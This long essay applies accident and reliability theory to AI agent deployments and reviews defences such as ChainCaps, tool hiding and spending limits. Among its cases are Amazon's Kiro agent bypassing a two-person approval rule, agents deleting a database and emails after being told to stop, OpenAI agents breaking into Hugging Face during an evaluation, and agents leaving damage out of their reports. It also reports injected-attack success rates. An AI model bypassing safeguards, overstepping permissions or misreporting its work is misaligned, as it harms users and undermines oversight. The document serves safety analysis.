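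Even a count of tasks would not let researchers use the registry to test whether wider permissions cause more accidents, because the registry does not identify which agents had broad permissions. The field for the access that an agent's tools gave it is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. Kumar and colleagues also found too little information on how much authority the agent held and whether people could reverse what it did. In 390 records, the sources do not show whether any safeguard worked.

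The incident reports themselves lack the necessary detail. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, also had this problem when they studied 695 incidents from two general databases of AI failures. Reports so rarely described which actions an agent could take, or which ones needed approval, that the researchers could sort incidents only into low and high autonomy. They found all 12 of their failure types at both levels. Some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, or caused harm that nobody could undo.

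Classifying incidents by a single root cause also hides interactions between failures. Wang, Alam and colleagues gave each incident one root cause, and when a report named several, they chose the one closest to the agent's decision. The DataTalks.Club incident counts as "wrong target" under that rule, which is accurate but leaves out the missing file, the archive and the vanished backups. Counting root causes in such a catalogue would reveal no system accidents, even if the catalogue contained many.

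Some reports do mention permissions. In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro was using access inherited from an engineer to fix a bug. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The engineer's access contributed to that outage, but one accident cannot show whether such access makes accidents more frequent.

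## Can safeguards and careful organisations prevent these accidents?

Amazon already required two people to approve changes to live systems before the Kiro outage, but the agent bypassed this safeguard. Perrow warned that adding safety devices to complex, tightly coupled systems can backfire, because each device is one more part that can interact with the others and because people who trust it take bigger risks. Researchers on high reliability organisations are more hopeful, arguing that staff who are well trained, alert to small signs of trouble and free to stop the work can keep very hazardous systems safe.

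### The Fermi reactor

The Enrico Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted in October 1966 because of a safety feature its engineers had added. Liquid sodium cooled the reactor, entering at the bottom of the vessel and flowing up through the core. Lochbaum recounts in *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016) that late in the design, someone worried that a melting core would drip to the bottom, collect there and restart the chain reaction. Metal guides at the bottom would spread the molten fuel, and the engineers lined them with zirconium plates to protect them from the heat.

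Two of the six plates came loose, and the sodium carried them upwards. Lochbaum's *Meltdown Proof* (2013) describes later calculations and experiments suggesting that the loose lining blocked about 97 per cent of the flow through two fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that hold the fuel. In June 1966 workers noticed that the sodium leaving some assemblies was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than the rest. By August it was 40 to 47 per cent hotter. They suspected faulty thermometers and moved four assemblies to other positions to check. On 5 October radiation alarms went off and the operators shut the reactor down. Nearly 40 per cent of one assembly and about 25 per cent of another had melted.

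No abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped. According to *Fermi*, the NRC's short history of the plant, the reactor restarted three years and nine months later, so Dulac and colleagues are wrong that the accident permanently disabled it. The reactor then ran without the lining, which was meant to guard against a complete loss of coolant flow, because engineers had worked out that such a loss was impossible.

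The case shows that a safety device can cause the accident it was meant to contain. It is a weaker example of a system accident, because one loose part did the damage and four months of warnings gave the staff plenty of time to respond. Lochbaum thinks the design reviewers could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if the lining broke loose.

### When backups fail together

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, the political scientist who had studied nuclear weapons accidents, gave three reasons why more guards might reduce security. Norman illustrates them in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

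- Backups often share a weakness. The DC-10 airliner had several hydraulic lines in case one failed, but they ran through the same part of the fuselage, and an accident there destroyed them all.
- People check less carefully when they know that others will check too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down.
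- People take more risks once they feel safer.

Dulac and colleagues give examples of the first and third problems. An L-1011 airliner lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the same seal off each of them. Managers accepted the cold weather for the Challenger space shuttle's last launch partly because each critical joint had a second rubber seal, but the first seal's failure caused the second to fail. Norman adds a fourth problem, that the most dedicated workers bypass safeguards that slow them down, for example by propping open locked doors. Agents behave in much the same way when they use a stray credential because their own account can't do what the task requires.

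How much harm this does depends on numbers nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's examples, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because they leave the work to one another. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a small change in this assumption greatly changes the result. If each of *n* guards has effectiveness *e* and they otherwise succeed or fail independently, the group's effectiveness is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

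| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each extra guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and six guards are useless. With a 5 per cent cut, extra guards keep helping, but only a little after the third. Bunn found the results under Sagan's assumption implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers presumably know from experience that the guards do not all stop working. He read Sagan's argument as a warning to think the numbers through, not as a case against more guards, and recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks.

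A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared weaknesses. But the simulation started from Sagan's hypotheses, so it can only show what follows from them, not how real guards behave.

### Agents that check or repair other agents

A firm may add a second agent to check the first one's work or repair the damage it causes, but the second agent needs permissions of its own. An agent that checks refunds has to read the complaints, invoices, price list and payment ledger, and one that repairs faults has to be able to restart programs, restore files or cancel payments. Because nobody knows in advance what will break, a repair agent can easily end up with broader standing permissions than the agents whose damage it repairs.

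The second agent may also make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 per cent of tasks and a checker catches nine in ten of them. Mistakes then go unnoticed in 0.1 per cent of tasks. But if three in ten mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses all of those and catches nine in ten of the rest, so the unnoticed rate is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37 per cent. A second checker running the same model lowers the rate only to about 0.31 per cent, and adding more such checkers cannot lower it below 0.3 per cent. These rates are invented, but forecasting agents that ran on the same model made correlated errors, which gives some reason to expect shared mistakes.

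Even so, the flawed checker has removed almost two-thirds of the unnoticed mistakes. It leaves the firm worse off only if its own actions, together with the risks people take because of it, cause equally serious damage in more than 0.63 per cent of tasks. That is unlikely for a checker that can only read records and raise an alarm, but much more plausible for a repair agent that can delete things, since one bad repair might do more harm than hundreds of wrong refunds.

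Safeguards have caused accidents in software too, as one did in the Fermi accident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a badly formatted update to a widely used security scanner crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. AI companies run evaluations partly to find out whether a model is dangerous, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of them.

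Relying on a safeguard can still be worthwhile. When Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automatic check, users lost the chance to stop each action, but the check blocked most of the dangerous commands, whereas Anthropic's testers had let most of them through. The trade-off becomes worse if users respond by giving their agents access to systems they would previously have kept closed.

### Repairs that make an outage worse

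Firms that run online services keep engineers on call to deal with failures. Boris Tane, who has started a company to automate this work, proposes that agents respond first and call a person only when they are stuck. In August 2026 Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, published *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a forecast of where this could lead.

Hochstein expects agents to repair many failures, and points out that they will need permission to act without asking anyone. Eventually a failure will be too complicated for them. Tane assumes that the agents will then call a person, but Hochstein fears that they will first try several repairs and make things worse. The people who step in will then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done since. They may even have to work against agents that are still attempting repairs.

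This is a forecast, and Hochstein describes no case of it happening, though parts of it have happened separately. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database while trying to fix a mismatched credential, and a safety researcher's agent kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. One reader of Hochstein's post compared the scenario to what happened at the trading firm Knight Capital, where attempts to repair a software fault greatly increased the damage. People made those repairs, so the danger does not depend on AI. The same reader noted that agents may also act fast enough to stop some failures that people would reach too late.

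The result may therefore be fewer outages overall, but harder ones for the people who remain, who will also have had less practice. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which experienced engineers check an agent's diagnoses against their own knowledge of the system, while newer colleagues never acquire that knowledge because they have always had the agent. When a summary leaves out a crucial signal, an engineer applies the wrong repair, and the company concludes that the engineer should have checked. Allspaw presents this scenario as plausible.

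### How high reliability organisations work

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied an electricity grid, air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers to find out why a few organisations running complex, tightly coupled technology seemed not to fail badly. They did not dispute that most such organisations do at some point. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes what they saw on the carriers.

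Aircraft carriers have a good safety record even though aircraft take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are young and inexperienced, almost all leave within about 40 months, and the ship has to rebuild its working organisation roughly every 18 months. The researchers credited part of the good record to this turnover. Everyone is always teaching or learning a job, new officers question old habits, and long-serving petty officers defend the habits that work. They thought a stable, routine workplace was more likely to become complacent.

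The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but on the flight deck even the most junior sailor must stop operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. The school uses this practice to answer Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Long training gives people a common understanding of what to do, so an organisation can let those closest to the danger act at once without losing coordination.

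The crews were also cautious about change. They still wrote radar data with grease pencils, and they adopted a new method only after a unit had shown that it worked better in the field. When one ship had to cut its preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

*High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises the advice for managers that the psychologist Karl Weick and his colleague Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew from such findings. They advised managers to look for faint signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, stay close to daily operations, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the people with the most expertise decide. The workers at Fermi did neither of the first two when they treated rising temperatures as a probable instrument fault.

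The advice is sensible, but the studies behind it cannot prove that these habits cause safety. The researchers chose organisations that already had good records, and did not compare them with similar organisations that had the same habits but more accidents. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that they also studied units within larger organisations, such as flight operations, which are only one of an aircraft carrier's tasks. Care in one unit, such as a flight deck or a billing team, does not guarantee care across the whole organisation.

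### Sagan and nuclear weapons

Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, took the central belief of the high reliability school to be that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". He chose a case that ought to favour this view, the American nuclear forces, which had disciplined staff, constant training, many backups, and leaders with every reason to prevent an accident. He still found a long series of close calls in formerly classified archives, including several during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

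In one of his main cases, a backup for a warning system could have created a very convincing false warning. In 1968 a US bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and spread plutonium over the area. The bomber had been circling the early-warning radar at Thule so that, if contact with the radar broke off, commanders could learn whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. If it had crashed into the radar and one of its bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, commanders would have lost contact with both at once and seen signs of the blast, just as they would in an attack. The day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air.

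*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan concludes that the military had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected. He blamed the close calls on the inherent limits of organisational safety, not on incompetence. This favours Perrow's view, since the organisations were trying hard and still came close to disaster. But no accident ever set off a nuclear explosion, so a supporter of high reliability theory can argue that the safeguards worked.

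Sorting the close calls by what stopped them would make the record more decisive. Cases where a safeguard worked as designed support the high reliability school, while cases that depended on a lucky wind or one officer's hunch support Perrow. Investigators could sort incidents involving agents the same way, although some would fit both categories. The hosting company had deliberately set up the disaster backup that saved PocketOS's data, but PocketOS was lucky that it existed.

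### Reliable and safe are different things

Dulac and colleagues reject both theories in part. They agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but point out that there are other ways to make a system safer, such as simplifying the design or preventing wiring mistakes with plugs that fit only the right socket. They add that people can limit harm without foreseeing every accident, just as a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every possible cause of sinking.

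They argue that the high reliability school's examples were too easy. The organisations were loosely coupled and, by the researchers' own account, well understood. La Porte and a colleague wrote that such organisations make decisions with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and over 3,000 of them had waivers that let it fly with unresolved problems.

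The sailor's power to stop the work also looks less remarkable on this view. A junior sailor can call off a landing but cannot order one, and in peacetime the pilot can usually try again. Good local judgement may not be enough when a local decision commits other people to a course of action. Before the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine.

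This criticism goes a little too far. Dulac and colleagues write that the systems in these studies allow "perfect knowledge", but Rochlin and colleagues thought that probably nobody in the Navy knew all the tasks on a carrier and how they fitted together. Crews had to relearn much of their work when jets and angled decks arrived. A crew that knows each machine thoroughly can still be surprised by how the whole system behaves. The criticism is more convincing about slack, because a pilot who can abort a landing and try again has time to recover from a surprise.

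Dulac and colleagues also accuse the school of confusing reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires for a given time under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system and depends on whether its parts together cause harm. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although its legs and software both worked correctly. The legs produced a false signal when they unfolded, and the software treated it as a landing and shut the engines down too early. Conversely, an operator who breaks a rule to prevent an accident is unreliable in this sense but acts safely.

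Agents can also be reliable but unsafe, or the reverse. An agent that pays every refund correctly according to last year's price list is reliable but does harm. In the experiment with stronger tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unreliable but fairly safe, because it usually stopped and reported the errors. Kroll and colleagues make the related complaint that AI developers often treat a model's benchmark score as evidence that the system around it is safe. A better score may mean fewer component failures, but it does not measure what happens when a correct action interacts with a flaw in another system.

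### Do agent deployments meet the conditions?

Most agent deployments lack the stable technology that high reliability researchers found in the organisations they studied. An aircraft carrier replaces its crew gradually, so someone aboard always remembers how things work. A firm that switches its agents to a new model replaces them all at once, and the habits its staff learned for spotting the old model's mistakes may no longer apply. After a refit, a carrier's crew handles single aircraft for weeks before gradually increasing the traffic. A firm could introduce a new model in the same way, or keep the old one for longer, but either choice would delay the benefits.

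Near-complete knowledge is harder to achieve, because engineers can learn a good deal about the mail server and the billing program but cannot predict how an agent will respond to every message it reads. Hochstein expects predicting an agent's behaviour to get harder as models improve, because more capable agents will behave in more complicated ways without becoming more like people. Dulac and colleagues note that most accidents involving software come from a misunderstanding about what it should do in some situation, and a second program built on the same misunderstanding gives no protection. Broad permissions make the problem worse because they increase the number of situations people have to consider.

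Learning from near misses is the condition that agents could meet best. Their software can record every tool call, and engineers can reconstruct and rerun an incident, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did. An improved instruction can also reach every copy of an agent on the same day, whereas the Navy has to train each new crew. However, a faulty instruction reaches every copy just as quickly.

In practice, people have to notice the near misses first. Some agents in those tests often left the damage they had done out of their final messages. Engineers' habits can also hide problems. In Allspaw's account, people who work with AI develop private, unrecorded rules that prevent many failures, such as never letting an agent change the login code. Managers see a system that runs smoothly and do not know what keeps it that way. If they cut the time for review, the failures that follow may seem to have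 no cause.

Few firms could put safety above output even if they wanted to. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather, because its purpose is to practise flying safely. Most firms buy agents to get more work done, and every check uses up some of the time they hoped to save. Dulac and colleagues do not think that telling managers to put safety first solves this, since a firm that always did so would never launch anything. It has to decide how much risk is worth taking, and for that it needs to know roughly how large the risk is.

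A firm could come closer to all four conditions by giving an agent a few well-understood tasks, keeping the same model, and allowing time to cancel its actions. But these changes would also make the system more linear and more loosely coupled, so Perrow would expect few system accidents whatever the firm's culture. A firm whose agent has broad permissions on fast, poorly understood systems needs the high reliability studies most but gets the least help from them.

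### How careful organisations drift

Organisations that start out careful may not stay that way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 decision to launch Challenger and introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for people gradually accepting a breach of a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. The managers broke few rules and believed that the launch was safe.

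Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the same process threatens AI companies. They identify four causes and find all of them in AI development. Companies are under pressure to produce because they race one another to release models. They gain false confidence from past success by treating uneventful releases as evidence of safety. They separate safety teams from product teams, which keeps safety information from decision-makers. Oversight loses its independence because companies largely write and enforce their own safety rules.

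The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which Barkett and colleagues chose partly because investigators had documented them so fully. An organisation that cut the same corners without a disaster would never have received such an investigation. The researchers accept that their cases show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. They also admit that a company that revises its safety policy may be learning rather than drifting.

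Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or drifting. The rules of a learning company should change after new safety information, while those of a drifting company should become looser after a competitor's release. Researchers could test this on published safety policies, but Barkett and colleagues have not yet done so.

There is some evidence that firms using agents may drift too. Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often late in a session than early in it. Experienced users of Claude Code turn on full automatic approval more often than newer ones. Fatigue could explain the first finding, and justified trust could explain the second. But after a run of good results, users can easily trust an agent more than the evidence supports, because a short record cannot rule out rare accidents.

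Kroll and colleagues are more critical of organisations than Perrow was. They argue that before disasters such as Three Mile Island and Challenger, people usually knew about the hazards and did not act, and they call it a misconception that unforeseeable interactions were the cause. One of their examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The staff then changed the model's assumptions, and about two and a half years later rising rates helped bring the bank down.

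If accidents typically follow warnings, careful organisations could prevent many of the accidents that people call normal. Hindsight makes this pattern look more typical than it is, because investigators search for the one warning that came true and not for the thousands that did not. The recent agent accidents still give Kroll and colleagues some support. Railway's users had asked for years for tokens with narrower permissions before an agent used one of its tokens to destroy a customer's database.

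A firm can't prevent these accidents just by appointing a critic. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine or their colleagues treated it as a formality. They think a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from punishment and real influence over decisions. An agent told to criticise another agent's plan may have full access to information and no career to lose, but it still lacks influence if the firm lets the plan go ahead whatever the critic finds.

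Making one employee approve everything also does little to help. Kroll and colleagues describe the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the cyclist. People who only watch automation tend to lose track of what it is doing. An employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions a day is in a similar position, and may be blamed for an accident they had little chance to prevent.

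## Which changes reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

If people cannot reliably catch an agent's mistakes, a firm can change the systems the agent works on. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, Perrow (1999) recommended dividing risky systems into units joined by monitored links, although he accepted that this makes the systems less efficient. He also wanted engineers to design safety measures in from the start, because he thought measures added later caused a disproportionate share of accidents.

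The changes available for agents either cut complexity or loosen coupling.

| Change | What it alters | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions for one task at a time | Complexity | Interruptions when the task grows |
| Fewer visible tools | Complexity | Someone has to describe every tool |
| Separate agents for separate domains | Complexity | Agents have to exchange messages |
| Rules on combinations of tool calls | Complexity | Blocked work and policy upkeep |
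| Delayed deletion, backups out of the agent's reach | Coupling | Storage, and old data that lingers |
| Spending and rate limits | Coupling | Honest work stops on busy days |
| Staged changes | Coupling | Delay |

Reducing complexity requires knowing which connections are unnecessary or dangerous. But a spending limit works regardless of what caused the spending, so it also helps in accidents that nobody foresaw.

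### Narrower permissions and fewer tools

Firms usually give employees permissions by job role, because nobody could issue new ones for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out which permissions a task needs when someone assigns it. Even a highly capable agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in its system.

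Narrower permissions would have stopped the agent at PocketOS only if they had also covered files, because it found the token it misused in a file it could read. Parkinson and colleagues add that the permissions a task needs can change as the work reveals new subgoals. If the agent starts with few permissions, users have to approve each extension, and they are likely to approve broad ones to get the work done.

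Software can also control which tools the agent sees at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a method that hides tools the agent doesn't need, such as those that send, forward or delete email when the task is to summarise one. The method needs a description of what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. Reading is low risk, a reversible change is medium, and an irreversible action or a transfer of money is high. The software gives riskier tools a larger penalty, searches for the sequence of tools that reaches the goal with the lowest total penalty, and shows the agent only the next tool in that sequence. A risky tool stays hidden until a trusted step, such as the user confirming a recipient, has authorised it.

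Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with 100 tools. A scripted agent that could see every tool had 26 risky ones in view at each step. With the method, it had an average of 0.18 in view and still completed every task. They also planted malicious instructions in 80 of the tasks and ran seven language models on them. With a simpler filter that ignored risk, the models called a dangerous tool in 25 per cent of attacks, compared with none under the full method. The full method used about 17 per cent more text per task.

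With a bad setting, the method can stop the agent from completing tasks. When the software assigned risky tools only a small penalty, it planned shortcuts that used them but then withheld them, and half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed. The method also rates each tool separately, so it can miss a dangerous combination of tools that are harmless on their own.

Neither measure would have stopped the wrong refunds, because the agent used each permission for the task that required it. Narrower permissions help most when an agent would otherwise act outside its task.

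### ChainCaps

Permissions that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and an agent with broad permissions has too many combinations for anyone to write a rule for each. ChainCaps, a system by Jiang and colleagues, requires only one description per tool because its rules stay attached to the data as it moves.

Each piece of data carries a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. An entry might allow emails to one address or writing to one folder. A proxy, which is software that sits between the agent and its tools, keeps track of the budgets. When a tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into a result *y*, the result's budget is

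B(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ B(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ B(*x*ₖ)

Pass(*t*) is the widest budget that the tool may hand on, and the symbol ∩ keeps only what all the sets have in common.

An agent might have to summarise a confidential salary file, compare it with public figures and email the summary to a mailing list. The summarising tool gives the summary the same permissions as its inputs.

| Step | Budget of the result |
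|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Show to the user |
| Fetch public pay figures | Show to the user, email to anyone |
| Summarise both | Show to the user |
| Email the summary | Blocked, because the summary's budget does not include email |

The agent had permission to make each of these calls. The user can still read the summary, and the firm can issue a signed token that lets this summary go to this list once.

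Each step can only remove permitted destinations, so rewriting or mixing data never adds one. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the proxy lets data reach a destination without a token, data from every contributing source was allowed to go there from the start. Nobody has to foresee the chain of calls, as long as someone has labelled the sources and destinations correctly and the proxy can detect the data moving. This partly answers Perrow, because it prevents a class of accidents without anyone having to list them.

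Jiang and colleagues ran five models on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks, three times each. Without ChainCaps, between 25 and 68 per cent of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With it, at most 4.8 per cent did, and the models completed 96 to 100 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The proxy typically added 0.13 milliseconds to a call. Most of the remaining failures happened where the proxy could not follow the data, for example when an agent wrote a script to run later.

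The quality of the descriptions mattered more than speed. In a separate test, ChainCaps with expert-written descriptions blocked every attack and let all the ordinary tasks finish. With naive descriptions, it blocked only 27.3 per cent of attacks, and half of the ordinary tasks failed.

Even with good descriptions, the proxy blocks some actions needlessly. It cannot determine which parts of what a model has read influenced the model's next sentence, so everything the agent writes after opening the salary file inherits the file's budget. The proxy would also block an unrelated email to a customer an hour later. On ordinary tasks chosen to be difficult, ChainCaps raised false alarms in 45 per cent of cases, and clearing the record between tasks reduced this to 20 per cent.

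These tests concern leaks, mostly with an attacker involved. ChainCaps controls where data goes but does not check whether it is correct. Last year's prices may legitimately be used to calculate a refund, so ChainCaps would not have stopped the wrong refunds.

### Policies computed for a session

A firm can also block a dangerous combination of tools before the agent starts work. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, by researchers at Microsoft, describes a system in which every tool has a policy. The policy specifies the highest sensitivity level of the data the tool handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted), whether that data must stay inside the firm, and which networks the tool may run on.

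When an agent requests several tools, the software combines their policies by taking the strictest value of each item, so adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter. The software refuses the combination if the policies contradict each other, or if confidential data would share a session with a tool that sends data outside.

The software has to check the whole set together, because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool is allowed to run only on networks A and B, another only on B and C, and a third only on A and C. Every pair has a network in common, but no network is allowed for all three.

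During the session, the software also records the most sensitive data the agent has read. In one scenario, an agent looks up employees' salaries and then tries to upload a file to the cloud. The software blocks the upload and ends the session. Only three scenarios demonstrate this feature.

They tested the first part by writing 16 policies for 32 tools and checking every pair and triple of policies. By default, every tool needs clearance for the most sensitive data in the set. A looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps sensitive data inside the firm.

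| Mode | Pairs refused | Triples refused |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 79.2% | 95.5% |
| Looser | 42.5% | 60.5% |

These figures are shares of possible combinations, so a firm whose agents mostly work at one level of sensitivity would see fewer refusals. But the email policy was incompatible with every other policy in both modes. An agent could not read the staff wiki and send an email in the same session, and few office assistants could work under that rule.

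The researchers defend strictness by arguing that a firm can recover from blocking legitimate work, because someone complains and the firm corrects the policy, but cannot take back a leak. This is a good argument about leaks, but ending a session can also do harm. If the software stops an agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, the next agent may pay it again.

### Permissions spread over several agents

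ChainCaps and the session policies both act while an agent works. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, analyses a group of agents before anyone deploys them, to find permissions that are narrow individually but combine through the group. In simplified form, the analysis has five steps:

1. Draw the firm as a tree, from the whole company through its divisions and departments down to single resources, and label the sensitive ones.
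2. Calculate the distance between each pair of resources as *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1). *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company at depth 0, and *F* rises from 1 to 2 with sensitivity.
3. Draw an arrow from one agent to another if the second can read something the first can write, or if the two can exchange messages. Leave out the arrow if the permissions involved are closer together than a chosen threshold.
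4. For each agent, add up everything it may do and everything that the agents it can reach along the arrows may do. Parisel calls this its effective autonomy.
5. Reject the design if an agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, if nobody has authorised one of the arrows, or if the arrows let agents defeat a separation of duties.

In Parisel's example with ten agents, finance and engineering both belong to a division at depth 1, so two highly sensitive resources in these departments are 1.75 × 2^−3, or about 0.22, apart. One agent writes evidence into a queue, and another reads the queue before deciding whether to release something to the first. Both stay within the limit of 0.5, so each would pass a review of its own reach. The analysis flags the pair because the first agent can influence the decision on its own request.

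If the firm counted the billing program as an agent, the analysis could also show a path from the shared folder through the invoices to the payment system, even though nobody knew about the program's flaw. But it might also show hundreds of harmless paths. Parisel offers no test beyond the example, so nobody knows how many flagged designs would cause harm. The method also ignores timing, outages and financial losses, and its distance measure does not distinguish reading a record from deleting it.

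### One broad agent or many narrow ones

Replacing one broadly permissioned agent with several narrow ones limits the damage each can do, but the narrow agents then have to communicate. This raises Perrow's dilemma that tight coupling requires central control but unexpected interactions require local control. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal* that he found risky systems usually erred towards central control, and he saw no clear solution short of a massive, inefficient redesign.

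A single agent with broad access resembles central control. It has the complaints, invoices and payments in one record, so it can detect when total refunds are too high. A narrow billing agent may have information about the billing program's oddities, but its only information about a complaint is what another agent passes on. The simulated customer service agents with separate compensation limits often exceeded their shared cap.

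Splitting work among several agents can also reduce performance. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four ways of organising several, using the same tools and computing budget. Across 260 configurations, the change in performance ranged from a gain of 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, which divides easily, to a loss of 70 per cent on planning, where each step depends on the last. Groups did relatively badly on tasks that involved many tools and on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time. Both conditions are likely to hold for an office agent with broad permissions, so splitting its work may reduce performance considerably.

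In the same study, central coordination helped to contain errors. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their work. Yet *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through a central hub and more slowly through decentralised groups. These results can both be true if a coordinator stops errors when it checks messages but spreads them when it only forwards messages. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that shared memory also makes a failure much harder to reverse.

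A coordinator can undo much of the benefit of splitting access among agents. If it can tell the payments agent to pay, it effectively has permission to make payments.

One possible compromise is modeled on air traffic control, which Dulac and colleagues describe as dividing the sky into sectors and strictly limiting how one sector hands an aircraft to the next. Similarly, a complaints agent could send the payments agent a form with only an invoice number and an amount. The payments agent would check the amount against the current price list and pass unusual cases to a person. Central control could then consist of a daily cap on payments and a way to stop them all, neither of which requires understanding any particular complaint.

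The dilemma is therefore less severe when stopping is safe, because stopping must be fast but requires little understanding of the problem. The dilemma remains when stopping does harm, as turning off the coolant pumps did at Three Mile Island.

### Undo, limits and stages

Backups are among the cheapest ways to loosen coupling. In the database experiment, the vendors' minimum backups prevented all permanent data loss from scripted mistakes. Backups need storage and a credential that the agent cannot reach. Keeping deleted data is also a problem when a customer has asked the firm to erase it.

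Limits on single payments are not enough, because many small payments can add up. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attack that split a payment into small pieces. The attack always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. An accident can take the same form, as it did with several hundred small refunds. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) and named limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

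Such a limit makes the worst loss easy to calculate. If an agent can pay out at most $500 an hour and someone notices a problem within eight hours, the firm loses at most $4,000, whatever combination of faults caused it. But after a product recall, hundreds of customers who are owed refunds have to wait until someone raises the limit.

Staged changes work only if the early cases reveal the fault. Suppose the firm sends 20 refunds and waits a day before sending the rest. If one customer in ten reports a wrong refund, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 18 per cent. Customers who receive too much money may not report it, so the firm should check some of the refunds itself.

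### Attention, delay and upkeep

When agents have narrow permissions, users often have to answer more approval requests. The safeguards in *Approve What, Exactly?* blocked none of 97 ordinary tasks and required an average of 0.75 approvals per task, but the approvers were simulated. At that rate, a firm whose agents carry out 200 such tasks a day would have to answer about 150 requests a day.

Approval requests hold up work until someone answers them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested five harnesses, the programs that run agents, and four of them wait indefinitely for an answer. This is safer than approving automatically, but a request made in the evening can stop a job until morning. Users can avoid the interruptions by choosing "always allow", but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that this silently widens what the agent may do.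 Refusing a request is also risky. According to Salerno and colleagues, agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal, but the user may have objected to the action itself, not just the method.

Someone also has to keep the policies up to date as tools change. The Microsoft researchers suggest that each tool's developers write its policy and a central security team sets minimum standards. The developers know the tool best, but they are tempted to make its policy as permissive as possible so that the tool runs smoothly.

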